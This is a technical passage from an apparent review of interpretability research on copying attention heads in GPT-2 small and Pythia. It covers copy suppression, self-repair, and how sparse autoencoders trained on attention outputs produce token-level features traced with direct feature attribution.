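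Wang and colleagues could not explain what the positional signal was. Putting more text before the sentence barely changed the gap (3.57 against 3.56), which rules out absolute position. They guessed that the signal was the distance between the two mentions. Kissane and colleagues later used an autoencoder to trace it to whether the repeated name had come before or after "and".

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked at the same connections in the weights. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 components, each of which reads one direction from the residual stream and writes one direction back:

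$$W_O W_V = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, a_k b_k^\top$$

Here $b_k$ is the direction read, $a_k$ is the direction written, and $s_k$ is the strength. Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly each component of one head feeds into the matrices of a later head. Head 3.0 feeds the S-inhibition heads mainly through two of its 64 components, and each S-inhibition head feeds name mover 9.9 mainly through one or two components.

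They then set the output of head 8.10 to a multiple of one such direction. A large multiple with one sign shifted the name mover's attention away from the first name, and one with the opposite sign shifted it away from the second, whatever the names were. The direction was computed from the weights alone, not from any sentence, so it can't have carried a name. This is good evidence that later heads read a pointer from this channel, but it doesn't show what the other 62 components of head 3.0 carry.

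Wang and colleagues checked that heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend to earlier copies of a token even in random text, but said they had not examined what these heads' OV circuits write. The number of lexical features depends on this. If head 3.0 writes only a pointer, an autoencoder could describe its output with a handful of features such as "this token is a repeat". If it also writes the token's identity, there could be a separate feature for every common token. Changing the source token, the usual test for a source-token feature, does little to distinguish these cases because the source and current tokens are the same. Replacing the earlier "John" with "Peter" removes the match, so the head stops attending there and the feature switches off in either case.

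The name movers' queries contain information about both names and positions. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) split the input to head 10.0 into features for the two names and their positions. The S-inhibition heads contributed the repeated name and the position. The two name movers in layer 9 contributed the correct name, so a head in layer 10 can respond to a prediction that layer 9 has already written, as copy suppression requires.

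### Copy suppression on "All's fair in love and"

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers help the model hedge its bets. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found a more general explanation by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. Their example is the prompt "All's fair in love and", where the next word should be "war":

1. Components in earlier layers copy "love", so the residual stream at "and" already favours "love" as the next token.
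2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love", because "love" is the token the model is predicting.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The reason for the attention in step 2 is unusual. An induction head matches the current token against tags left by a previous-token head. Head 10.7 instead matches the current prediction against the tokens in the context. Let $u_{\text{love}}$ be the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "love", and let $m_{\text{love}}$ be the first MLP's output for the token "love" on its own. McDougall and colleagues use $m$ in place of the embedding because later layers of GPT-2 small seem to identify tokens mostly by it. The simplest version of the attention score is then

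$$u_{\text{love}}^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, m_{\text{love}}$$

McDougall and colleagues computed this score for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, with a row for each predicted token and a column for each possible context token. In 95.72% of rows, the largest entry was on the diagonal. So if the model is predicting only "love", "love" attracts more attention from head 10.7 than any other token.

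GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so this result could just mean that the head attends to copies of the current token. McDougall and colleagues therefore put $m$ on both sides, to represent a current token instead of a prediction, and the pattern became much weaker. Duplicate-token head 3.0 showed the opposite, with much better matches when both sides represented actual tokens. This also partly tests whether the QK circuits of duplicate-token heads detect identical tokens, which Wang and colleagues had wanted to check but did not.

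The OV table for head 10.7 lists the head's effect on every logit when it attends to a given token. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that fell most, out of more than 50,000. The exceptions included many function words, such as "of", "the" and "in". On web text, where a source position also holds information about the surrounding text, the source token was among the ten most suppressed in 78.24% of position pairs with more than 10% attention.

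The head therefore carries token identity with a negative sign, though not always for the exact token. In 42% of those pairs, the source token was in the bottom ten but another token ranked lower. In 90% of these cases the other token was closely related, such as "prison" for "prisons" or "wrapping" for "Wrap". McDougall and colleagues call this semantic copy suppression, but their definition covers only capitalisation, spacing, plurals, shared roots and how a word splits into tokens, so a feature that groups such variants still counts as lexical.

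### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues tested how much of head 10.7's behavior this account covers by deleting everything else the head does. The head's output is a sum of contributions $r_j$, one per source position, and they restricted this sum in two ways.

The OV ablation keeps only the part of each contribution that pushes directly against the source token. If $\hat u_j$ is the unit vector that raises the logit of the token at position $j$, then

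$$r_j \;\rightarrow\; \min(0,\; r_j\cdot \hat u_j)\,\hat u_j$$

The QK ablation keeps the head's contributions from the 5% of source tokens that the model gives the highest probability just before the head acts, and replaces the rest with averages. On "All's fair in love and", the QK and OV ablations together keep the contribution from "love" that makes the model less likely to predict "love" again, and remove almost everything else.

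McDougall and colleagues compared the model's predictions before and after using KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The baseline replaces the head's whole direct contribution to the logits with its average. The share of the effect explained is

$$1 - \frac{\text{average divergence with only copy suppression kept}}{\text{average divergence with the whole contribution replaced}}$$

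With both restrictions in place, this came to 76.9%. The OV ablation alone preserved 81.1% and the QK ablation alone 95.2%.

The 81.1% figure is the most relevant one for lexical features. It means the head keeps about four-fifths of its effect on the predictions when each source position can write along only one direction, determined by its token. An autoencoder could represent this restricted output with one feature per token.

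The same ablations also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though less than for head 10.7. Copy suppression accounts for 82% of head 10.7's effect when measured by the average change in loss, but only 45% when measured by the average absolute change in loss.

The 95.2% figure also overstates how well the attention is understood, because keeping the top 5% of predictions is a loose filter. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues recomputed the attention to each token using only the part of the residual stream that predicts that token, which preserved 25% of the effect. Adding related word forms and a learned scale and offset for every token raised this to 61%. Some other direction in the residual stream also influences where the head attends, but they couldn't identify what it represents. It seems to come from the same components that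 write the prediction, so the head may still be doing copy suppression in these cases, but in a way the simple formula doesn't capture.

### Why removing a copying head can seem harmless

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit gap fell by only 5% because later heads made up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. Copy suppression explains part of this effect. With the name movers gone, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and stop pushing its logit down. McDougall and colleagues measured how much each later head's contribution rose after the removal, and heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39% of the total increase.

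Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. Without the name movers, they attend to it more and copy it themselves. Removing one copying head can therefore understate how much that head normally contributes, and the same problem could affect tests of a feature that switch off the head that writes it.

McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces suppression heads. The heads may keep the model from being overconfident. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turned GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident, but this might be a side effect rather than the reason the heads form. Another possibility is that they correct crude copying by earlier layers.

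The QK pattern also appears in GPT-2 medium, and Pythia models contain heads that suppress copied tokens more weakly, but McDougall and colleagues have no detailed account of either. They found that head 10.7 scores highest in GPT-2 small on a test of negative induction with random tokens. This suggests that the heads Olsson and colleagues found that score well on prefix matching but negatively on copying may also be doing copy suppression.

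Some heads that look similar can't perform all three steps. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a small model, trained to sort lists, in which a suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head. The suppressing head attends to the same tokens and suppresses them, but it can't respond to the copying head's prediction because it has no access to that head's output.

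### Copying comes first in training

If suppression corrects crude copying, copying should develop first. *Copying Before Suppression*, by Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin, reports this order in Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. For a period early in training, all three tend to rank the repeated name above the correct one on IOI. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the smallest model ranked the correct name higher on only 31.7% of prompts, which is worse than guessing. Its loss on ordinary text kept falling during this period. At this stage, neither name was the top prediction on 98.67% of prompts, so the comparison is between two fairly unlikely answers.

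Dahiya and Blondin searched for heads responsible for the wrong preference and found 21 of 144 in the smallest model. On prompts with new names and templates, they replaced the output of these heads with an average over prompts in which no name repeats. The logit gap moved toward the correct name by 0.804 in the smallest model, and by 0.285 and 0.381 in the two larger models. These heads therefore contributed to the wrong preference, but the result doesn't show that they did so by copying.

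The heads might instead have detected that "John" was a repeat and boosted whatever name was repeated. The value-vector substitution described earlier can distinguish this from copying because it changes only the name that the heads read at the first mention. A copying head should then write the new name.

The output followed the substituted name in all three models:

| Pythia model | Change in logit of repeated name | Change in logit of substituted name |
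|---|---|---|
| 160M | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| 410M | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| 1B | −0.364 | +0.417 |

Two other tests count against repetition as the cause. If a match between the two mentions gave a name an extra boost, having the name in both places should raise its logit by more than the sum of the two separate effects. In every model, it raised the logit by less. Dahiya and Blondin also found a direction at the second mention that distinguishes repeated names from new ones. Removing it lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 31.7% to 23.0% at the strongest setting. The model could evidently detect repetition by this point, but this didn't cause the wrong answers.

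Copy suppression developed later in training. In the finished 160M model, the head that helps most on IOI is 8.9, which attends from the final token to the second "John" and lowers the logit of "John". When accuracy was lowest, this head put less than 1% of its attention on that token. A thousand steps later it put 85% there, and accuracy had begun to recover. When Dahiya and Blondin copied the finished head's weights into the early model, the logit gap rose from −0.753 to 0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value. Equivalent transplants moved the gap 68% of the way in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model.

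This fits the idea that suppression corrects for copying, though it doesn't show that one causes the other to develop. The suppressing heads in Pythia lower the logit of the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, whereas head 10.7 in GPT-2 small lowers the logit of "Mary", the right answer, because the name movers have just predicted it. These might be two different mechanisms with a similar effect on the logits. Dahiya and Blondin limit their account of copying and suppression to the three Pythia models, although two GPT-2 runs and OLMo-1B showed related reversals during training.

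### What the four kinds of head write

Previous-token, induction, duplicate-token and copy-suppression heads all read from a particular earlier token, but for different reasons and with different results:

| Head | Why it attends to a token | What it writes | Effect on that token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token (4.11) | The token is just before the current one | The token's identity, as a tag for later heads | Can be close to none |
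| Induction (5.5) | The token followed an earlier copy of the current one | The token's identity, as a prediction | Raises it |
| Duplicate-token (3.0) | The token is the same as the current one | That the current token is a repeat, with a pointer to the earlier copy; possibly also its identity | Not established |
| Copy-suppression (10.7) | The model is already predicting the token | The token's identity, with a negative sign | Lowers it |

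Three of the four kinds of head write output that depends on which token they read, so each could give a dictionary many features for individual tokens. For duplicate-token heads, however, the best evidence concerns a pointer that works the same way for any name. Kissane and colleagues found features for both duplicate tokens and copy suppression in GPT-2 small, but a feature that detects duplicates in general wouldn't count as lexical.

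Copy suppression also complicates the labels. An autoencoder's activation strengths can't be negative, so it would need separate directions for "predict 'Mary'" and "avoid 'Mary'", and one layer could then have two lexical features for the same name. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, however, name mover 10.0 and head 10.7 often attend to the same name at the same time. An autoencoder trained on all the heads together might combine their outputs into a single feature whose effects on the logit of "Mary" largely cancel. Anyone who labelled that feature by the tokens it makes more likely could easily miss its connection to "Mary".

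## The first autoencoder on attention outputs, January 2024

Researchers who studied copying before 2024 usually chose a head first and then tested it on names or random tokens. In January 2024, Kissane and colleagues instead trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of a whole attention layer and then looked at what its features responded to. Bricken and colleagues had applied the method to the MLP of a one-layer model three months earlier. One of the first features Kissane and colleagues found was "'board' is next by induction".

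### Tracing a feature to heads and positions

Attention outputs have an advantage over MLP outputs here, because a feature's activation splits into a simple sum. Take one destination position, and let $z_h$ be the $z$ vector of head $h$ there. The autoencoder's input is all the $z_h$ joined end to end. The encoder has a weight vector $w_k$ for feature $k$, which splits into one slice per head, $w_{k,h}$. Before ReLU, the feature's activation is

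$$p_k = \sum_h w_{k,h}^\top z_h + c_k = \sum_h \sum_j A_{hj}\, w_{k,h}^\top v_{hj} + c_k$$

Here $A_{hj}$ is the attention that head $h$ puts on source position $j$, $v_{hj}$ is the head's value vector at that position, and $c_k$ collects the learned constants. Kissane and colleagues call this split direct feature attribution (DFA). Each term in the double sum multiplies how much the head attends to a position by how well the value vector there matches the feature. Summing over positions gives DFA by head, and summing over heads gives DFA by source position.

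The split is exact when the feature is active, since ReLU then changes nothing, but it treats the attention weights as fixed. In the "Harry Potter" example, DFA would attribute the activation of a "'Potter' is next" feature to the earlier "Potter" and none of it to the "Harry" before it, even though the head attended to that "Potter" because of that "Harry".

To summarise a feature over a whole dataset, they square each head's contributions, add up the squares and divide by the total for all heads. Squaring increases the largest contributor's share. If one head always contributes 4 and another always contributes 1, the first gets 16/17 of the total, or 94%, although it supplies only 80% of the activation.

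A second measure needs no data at all. The decoder direction $d_k$ also splits into one slice per head, and the length of a slice shows roughly how strongly that head writes the feature. The share for head $h$ is

$$a_{k,h} = \frac{\lVert d_{k,h}\rVert_2}{\sum_{h'}\lVert d_{k,h'}\rVert_2}$$

This makes it easy to sort an entire dictionary by head, and it is why Kissane and colleagues trained on $z$ vectors and not on the layer's final output, where the heads' contributions have been summed. They expected to find the same features in either place, because only a linear map lies between the two. That seems reasonable, though the map stretches some directions and shrinks others, so the same reconstruction error would add a different amount to each autoencoder's loss.

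The two measures sometimes give different results. For a feature active in questions starting with "Which", DFA showed one head as important and the decoder weights did not, and the researchers had no explanation. The decoder measure also gives a lot of weight to small slices. Suppose a layer has eight heads and 90% of a feature's squared length lies in one of them, with the rest spread evenly over the other seven. The main slice then has length 0.95 and the others about 0.12 each, so the main head's share is only 53%.

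### Why a copying head should produce token features

One can use the equations to work out more exactly when a copying head should produce token features. The following argument is a reconstruction, not a published result, and the numbers in its example are invented.

If a head puts all its attention on one position $j$, and its value vector there depends only on the token, then $z_h = v_j$ and $z_h$ has one possible value per token. The sparsest way to describe each of these values is to give it its own direction.

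In the extreme case, a dictionary may use only one element per input. *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) equates this case with vector quantization, whose best-known form is k-means clustering. K-means groups nearby points and gives each group a centre. If every token has its own point and there are enough centres, the best solution has one centre per token.

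*SplInterp* (2025) describes sparse autoencoders as a generalisation of k-means in which the reconstruction can vary within each region instead of staying fixed at a centre, and in which regions share the same decoder directions. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on "board" in one text and 0.9 in another, with the rest on a first token whose value vector is near zero. Because the reconstruction can vary, one direction can cover both cases at different strengths. Because regions share directions, an autoencoder also needs far fewer vectors than k-means when a layer has several heads. If eight heads each copied one of 50,000 tokens, k-means would need a centre for every combination, or $50{,}000^8$ of them. An autoencoder would need at most 8 × 50,000 = 400,000 directions and could activate one per head.

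Now take a vocabulary of four tokens, two instruments and two fruits, and a head with two-dimensional value vectors:

$$v_{\text{violin}} = (4, 3),\quad v_{\text{cello}} = (4, -3),\quad v_{\text{lemon}} = (-4, 3),\quad v_{\text{plum}} = (-4, -3)$$

The first number separates music from fruit, and the second separates the two words within each topic. For simplicity, all the autoencoder's learned constants are zero.

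When the head attends only to "violin", it produces $z = (4, 3)$. A feature with the direction (0.8, 0.6) reconstructs this exactly at strength 5. Three similar features cover the other tokens, so each input needs only one active feature. A different dictionary of four features, with the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), would also reconstruct every input exactly, but "violin" would need two active features, with strengths 4 and 3. The sparsity penalty is based on the sum of the strengths, which would be 7 instead of 5. For any fairly small penalty weight, the token features therefore have the lower loss.

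Now suppose the head spreads its attention evenly over a passage that mentions "violin" and "cello" equally often:

$$z = 0.5\,(4, 3) + 0.5\,(4, -3) = (4, 0)$$

The part that separates the two words has cancelled out. A single feature with the direction (1, 0) can reconstruct what remains at strength 4, and its obvious label is "music". The "violin" and "cello" token features could also reconstruct it, each active at 2.5, but the penalty would be 5 instead of 4.

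| Attention | $z$ | With token features | With a topic feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on "violin" | (4, 3) | One active at 5, no error | One active at 4, squared error 9 |
| All on "cello" | (4, −3) | One active at 5, no error | One active at 4, squared error 9 |
| Half on each | (4, 0) | Two active at 2.5, no error | One active at 4, no error |

So the same value vectors can give token features or topic features, depending on how sharply the head attends. The effect is stronger in real passages because they contain more than two words. If the word-specific parts of the value vectors point in unrelated directions, averaging 25 different words shrinks those parts about fivefold and leaves the shared part unchanged.

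Attention has to be concentrated on one token, but it can be spread over several positions where that token appears. A head that divides its attention among five earlier copies of "board" produces the same $z$ as a head that attends to one of them. If it divides its attention between "board" and "desk", neither token's feature alone can rebuild the resulting mixture.

The assumption that value vectors depend only on the token is less reliable. After the first layer, the vector at a source position also contains what earlier heads and MLPs added. If context shifts the value vector only slightly, each token's point becomes a small cloud, and one direction still covers most of it. If the shifts are larger, the clouds for different tokens overlap, and a feature for the context may reduce the loss more than a feature for the token.

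The OV circuit must also map different tokens to different value vectors. If it mapped "violin" and "cello" to the same vector, even perfectly sharp attention would yield a music feature. The value-vector substitution in *Copying Before Suppression* supports the assumption of distinct vectors for names, which are only a small part of the vocabulary.

Finally, the dictionary must be large enough. If the autoencoder in the example had only two features, the best two would be "music" and "fruit", even with perfectly sharp attention. In a larger vocabulary, the benefit of giving a token its own feature is proportional to how often the head copies that token, so rare tokens are the most likely to share a feature or have none.

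### A dictionary for a two-layer model

Kissane and colleagues started with GELU-2L, a two-layer language model, and trained the autoencoder on the attention outputs of its second layer. That layer has eight heads with 64 dimensions each, so the joined $z$ vector has 512 dimensions. The dictionary has 16,384 features, or 32 for every input dimension. The training text was 80% web pages and 20% code, and training took one night on a single GPU.

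On average, about 12 features are active at a position, and the reconstruction recovers 87% of the loss, compared with 79% for the MLP autoencoder of Bricken and colleagues. Twelve active features across eight heads is about one and a half per head, roughly what one would expect if most heads wrote one or two recognisable things at a time. This is only a loose check, since several heads can contribute to one feature.

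About 24% of the features were dead, leaving roughly 12,450 live ones. Kissane and colleagues judged 83% of 30 randomly chosen live features to be interpretable. With such a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% to 94%.

### "'board' is next by induction"

The researchers first noticed that this feature was active on repeated tokens, raised the logit of "board" more than that of any other token, and had an unusually long decoder slice for head 1.6. They guessed that it activates on the second occurrence of a token that was followed by "board" the first time, such as the second "mother" in a text about a motherboard.

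To check this, Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple program that flags such positions and compared its output with the feature. When the feature was strongly active, the program had nearly always flagged the position. Across a million tokens, the program also flagged 68 positions where the feature was inactive. They read all 68 and found that the pattern was technically there but "board" was clearly not the right prediction, often because the text contained a stronger case of induction for some other token. In one piece of code, for example, an opening quotation mark comes before "board" once but before "on" line after line.

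The DFA formula suggests why such misses happen. The contribution from "board" is multiplied by the attention it receives, and if most earlier matches are followed by "on", most of the attention goes to "on" instead. The feature seems to track what the head copies more closely than it tracks the textbook pattern. The miss rate depends on how often the pattern occurred in those million tokens, and 68 misses would be far more worrying in 100 occurrences than in 1,000.

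#### What produces the feature

Kissane and colleagues applied DFA to 10 million tokens. Head 1.6 accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation, and they confirmed that it is an induction head by checking its attention on repeated random tokens. Most of the variance came from source positions that contain "board", and among activations above 5, the share from these positions was over 99.9%.

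The last figure is the best evidence that the feature is lexical. If "panel" or "plank" at the source could also activate it strongly, those tokens would account for part of the variance, but at high activation strengths they account for almost none. However, the figure covers only ordinary text, where "panel" might rarely occupy the right position.

To trace the feature one step further back, they took a text containing "motherboard" twice and changed the first to "chalkboard". The second "mother" no longer had an earlier match, so the feature switched off. They then moved the outputs of individual layer-0 heads between the two versions to see which ones affected the feature. The output of head 0.2 at the first "board" was necessary for the feature to activate. Head 0.2 is a previous-token head, so it can supply the tag that head 1.6 needs.

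#### What the feature does

If the label is right, removing the feature should mainly hurt predictions of "board". Kissane and colleagues set its activation to zero wherever it was active in 10 million tokens, and 82% of the total increase in loss occurred where "board" was the correct next token. Most of the effect came directly through the logits. Effects through the MLP that follows the attention layer were smaller and less frequent, and only 55% of the loss increase they caused was on "board". The label therefore describes the feature's direct effect well but leaves out part of its effect through the MLP.

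#### Two rival explanations

Kissane and colleagues found that, in a repeated sequence of random tokens, the feature was active only where "board" was the token to copy. A general induction detector that happened to favour "board" in the sample should have been active throughout the sequence.

The feature might also just mean "'board' is next", regardless of the reason. They tested this with the prompt "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk", where the model confidently predicts "board". The feature was inactive, but it became active when they added "chalkboard" earlier in the sentence. The prediction is the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the earlier "board". This is a small test on handwritten prompts, but it isolates the effect of the earlier token and would be a good model for testing other supposed source-token features.

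#### Weak activations

At low strengths, the feature is much less pure, and many of its activations have no obvious connection to "board". Kissane and colleagues give three possible reasons. Their program missed some looser cases of induction, which they found by reading the examples. The model may store features in overlapping directions, so that an unrelated input slightly activates this one. The dictionary may also be too small. In that case, when the head copies a token that has no feature of its own, the autoencoder can approximate the result by weakly activating several features for other tokens.

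If the last explanation is right, the weak activations are also lexical, but for the wrong tokens. They matter less than you would expect from their number, because most of the feature's total activation comes from the strong cases. But sampling activations without regard to strength would make the feature look worse than its effect on predictions justifies.

### The search for similar features

Kissane and colleagues suspected that "board" was one of many such features and looked for the others automatically. They began with the 586 features for which head 1.6 had a share of at least 60% by decoder weights. This threshold is strict, because a head reaches it only if its slice is at least one and a half times as long as all the others combined.

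They then tested each candidate feature on 200 texts containing the token whose logit the feature raises most. If that token is "board", the feature should be inactive on the token before the first "board", because there is nothing to copy yet. When the same pair of tokens appears again, the feature should be active on the first token of the pair. A feature passed if it behaved this way more than 60% of the time.

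Of the 586 candidates, 450 passed the test. In a control group of 500 features for which head 1.6 had a share below 10%, only 3 passed.

These numbers answer two different questions, one about the head and one about the layer:

| | Features | Share of features written mainly by head 1.6 | Share of all live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 586 | 100% | 4.7% |
| Passed the behaviour test | 450 | 77% | 3.6% |

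Head 1.6 is mostly an induction head, judging by the features it dominates. But these features make up less than 4% of the live features in the dictionary. Kissane and colleagues put their share at about 5%, which corresponds to the 586 candidates rather than the 450 that passed.

The true share of induction features could well be higher than 3.6%, because features for which head 1.6 has a share between 10% and 60% were in neither group. Head 1.4 also shows some induction on random tokens, so a feature that the two heads write together could easily fall in that range. The control result suggests that about 0.6% of features with little connection to head 1.6 are induction features. Even if that rate applied to all the other live features, it would add at most 75.

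The behaviour test is easier to pass than the tests on "board". A general feature for "some token is next by induction" would be active before a repeated "board", so it would pass even though it isn't about any particular token. Two features could also share the same top token, so the 450 features may not represent 450 different tokens. Kissane and colleagues call the search a crude proof of concept, with many likely false positives and false negatives.

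The search covered only one kind of token feature from one head, so neither 3.6% nor 4.7% is an estimate of the lexical share of the dictionary. It would miss previous-token features, such as "the previous token is 'mother'", and current-token features, and the other seven heads may write many of both.

### One feature for every token

GELU-2L has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If head 1.6 needs a separate feature for each token, this family alone needs three times as many features as the whole dictionary has. Several such families in the same layer would multiply that number. Kissane and colleagues warned that larger models might need extremely wide autoencoders for this reason.

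Even if all 450 features are about different tokens, they cover less than 1% of the vocabulary. The head presumably copies many of the remaining tokens too, so the autoencoder must represent them in some other way or leave them in its reconstruction error.

Work on a different part of the model suggests that some tokens share features. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, studied autoencoders trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 small. They found that the most common tokens tend to have their own features, while less common tokens share a feature with tokens of similar meaning. Individual features responded to fewer tokens as dictionaries grew. They estimated that 35% to 45% of features in medium-sized dictionaries mainly reconstruct common single tokens.

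If attention outputs behave the same way, the size of the dictionary will affect how lexical its features look, even when the model is the same. A small dictionary would have features for groups of related words, which could be mistaken for features about meaning, and a larger one would split those groups into features for individual tokens. A count of lexical features is therefore hard to interpret without the number of live features.

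Dooms and Wilhelm also proposed a way to keep token features out of the dictionary. They add a table with one learned vector per token, and the decoder adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i + T_{\text{current token}}$$

The features then have to explain only what the token alone doesn't. In layer 8, this gave equally good reconstructions with about 25% fewer active features. Twenty features from each autoencoder were also scored by hand on a scale from 1 for single tokens to 5 for deep semantics. The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for a TopK autoencoder with the table, though the sample was small.

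The table would do little for the "board" feature, because at the second "mother" it supplies the vector for "mother", whereas the head has copied "board". A table for copying heads would need to look up the token at the source, which requires information about where each head attends.

The other solution is to build wider dictionaries. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing autoencoder features, hosts a wide 2024 autoencoder from OpenAI for the attention output of layer 0 of GPT-2 small. It has 131,072 features, enough for two complete families of 50,257 token features with about 30,000 left over. Its encoder and decoder contain about 200 million weights, more than all of GPT-2 small, though it covers only one of the model's 12 layers.

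Extra features help only if they activate. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* reports that 87% of the features were dead in a standard million-feature autoencoder trained on attention outputs of Llama-3.1-8B. That leaves about 130,000 live features, close to the size of the model's vocabulary. The likely cause is that attention outputs vary in relatively few directions. Their effective rank is about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. A feature that starts in a random direction may point largely away from the data and never activate.

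The researchers therefore initialized every feature inside the space that the data occupies. They also switched to an optimizer that updates a feature's weights only when the feature is in use. These changes cut the share of dead features from 87% to below 1%. The researchers leave open whether the low rank causes dead features or is only correlated with them. Still, the result resolves much of the practical concern from 2024, since a million live features could include a separate feature for every token in seven or eight such families.

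Even a wide enough dictionary would be an odd description of what the head does, because it would list the results of the induction rule one by one without describing the rule. The rule is the same for every token, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as behaviour that should generalise across tokens and positions. In GELU-2L, the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ of head 1.6 perform the copying for the entire vocabulary with about 65,000 numbers in total, whereas fifty thousand features for the joined $z$ vector would take about 51 million. The autoencoder is still useful for showing which token the head has copied at a given position.

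### Code completion by the same head

Kissane and colleagues also asked whether head 1.6 does anything besides induction. They replaced its output with an average on 5,120 texts. Of the 450 induction features, 443 switched off, which confirms that these features depend on the head and that the decoder weights had correctly identified it.

They then picked three features that they attributed to head 1.6 but that almost never behaved like induction features. All three make predictions in computer code. For each one, they measured the model's average loss at the positions where the feature is active, first normally and then with one head's output replaced by an average. Head 1.0 served as a control.

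| What the feature predicts | Normal loss | Without head 1.6 | Without head 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular punctuation marks | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Underscores, mostly in variable names | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Variable names | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.26 |

Removing the head hurts predictions of variable names most, almost tripling their loss, while removing the control head does not affect them. The result for punctuation is less clear, since removing the control head does about a third as much damage as removing the head itself. The experiment removes the head's entire output, so it shows that the head matters at these positions but not that it acts through these features.

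This is good evidence that head 1.6 does more than induction, but weaker evidence that it does more than copy. The behaviour test requires the same two tokens to repeat in the same order. Variable names and underscores usually appear earlier in a program, and a head could attend to the earlier occurrence and copy it without matching the token before it. The one-layer models of Elhage and colleagues contained many heads that copy in this simpler way.

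DFA by source position could resolve this. If the underscore feature gets most of its activation from earlier underscores, it is a source-token feature, though not an induction feature. If the activation comes from many different tokens that are typical of code, it is closer to a topic feature. The researchers suggested adding such a check to their search but didn't have time for it. The same uncertainty applies to the 136 candidates that head 1.6 dominates but that failed the behaviour test. Some may be about code in general, while others may be about individual tokens that the head attends to through a different mechanism.

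## Token features across the twelve layers of GPT-2 small, 2024

Most of the token features that Kissane and colleagues identified in GELU-2L came from a single induction head. GPT-2 small is a better test of whether copying in general produces such features, because researchers had already found all four kinds of copying head in it by other methods. Kissane and colleagues trained an autoencoder on each of its 12 attention layers. If copying heads produce token features, these features should appear in the same layers as the heads, and their decoder weights should point to those heads.

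Mostly, they do. The table gives one real feature from each of six families:

| Layer | Family and example | Main heads | Source token according to DFA | Effect on logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Previous token: "I follow 'Dave'" | 2.2, with several others | "Dave", one position back | Almost none |
| 3 | Duplicate token: "I am a repeat, and my earlier copy followed 'and'" | 3.0 | The earlier copy of the current token | No typical effect reported |
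| 5 | Induction: "a hyphen is next" | 5.5 | The hyphen after the earlier copy | Raises the hyphen |
| 9 | Name mover: "'John' is next" | 9.9, 9.6 | An earlier "John" | Raises "John" |
| 9 | Successor: "'16' came before, so add 1" | 9.1 | An earlier "16" | Raises "17" most |
| 10 | Suppression: "not 'paper' again" | 10.7 | An earlier "paper" | Lowers "paper" |

The researchers found these families through two surveys, neither of which measures what share of a dictionary's features are lexical. In the first, they rated 30 random live features per layer for interpretability, and a feature could pass whether it concerned a token, a topic or a point of grammar. The share that passed ranged from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4. The samples are small, so the 95% confidence interval for layer 8 is wide, from 41% to 77%. The interval for layer 0 starts at 82%, so the gap between those two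 layers is probably real, but most differences between neighbouring layers could be chance.

The second survey covered the ten features with the largest decoder share for each of the 144 heads. That is at most 1,440 of the 344,064 features, or 0.4%, and the selection favours features that depend on one head. The annotator mostly didn't know which heads other researchers had studied, so the agreement with earlier work on induction, previous-token and duplicate-token heads is fairly good evidence. But Kissane and colleagues point out that familiar behaviours are easier to spot, so their list may be missing less familiar families.

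### From single tokens to phrases

In layers 0 to 3, most of the top features concern single tokens or pairs of tokens. The top six features for head 0.1 are all variants of "of", and other features in layers 0 and 1 activate after a particular letter, such as "S" or "L". A head can attend to the position it writes to, so an attention layer can produce current-token features as well as source-token features.

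The "I follow 'Dave'" feature activates on the token after "Dave" in phrases such as "Dave Grohl" and "Dave Chappelle". Head 2.2, one of the previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, has the largest share of its decoder weights at only 18%, and head 2.4 has 17%. Converted directly to logits, the feature's direction raises no token by more than 1.33, while a name-mover feature can raise its name by 7 or more. The small effect fits a feature that records the previous token, since such a feature doesn't need to predict that token.

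The same layer-10 feature, which predicts words like "he" and "his", shows a limit of DFA. Given "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", DFA attributes 0.52 of the feature's activation to "is", 0.31 to "friend" and 0.11 to "Dave". Kissane and colleagues then applied DFA again to what the heads had read at "is", a method they call recursive DFA. Part of what the heads had read came from layer 2, where the main feature was "I follow 'Dave'". The information about "Dave" had therefore travelled through "is", and a researcher who stopped at the first step would have named the wrong source token. The trace is incomplete because recursive DFA can't pass through an MLP, and the layer-5 MLP made the largest single contribution at that stage.

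From layer 4 to about layer 9, the top features become more abstract. Head 7.9 has features for phrases that give reasons, and head 8.8 has features for comparisons of quantity and time. The top features in layer 11 are again mainly about grammar and common word pairs. Token copying continues throughout, however. All ten top features of head 8.1 copy prepositions. DFA points to an earlier "with" or "from", and the feature raises the logit of that word.

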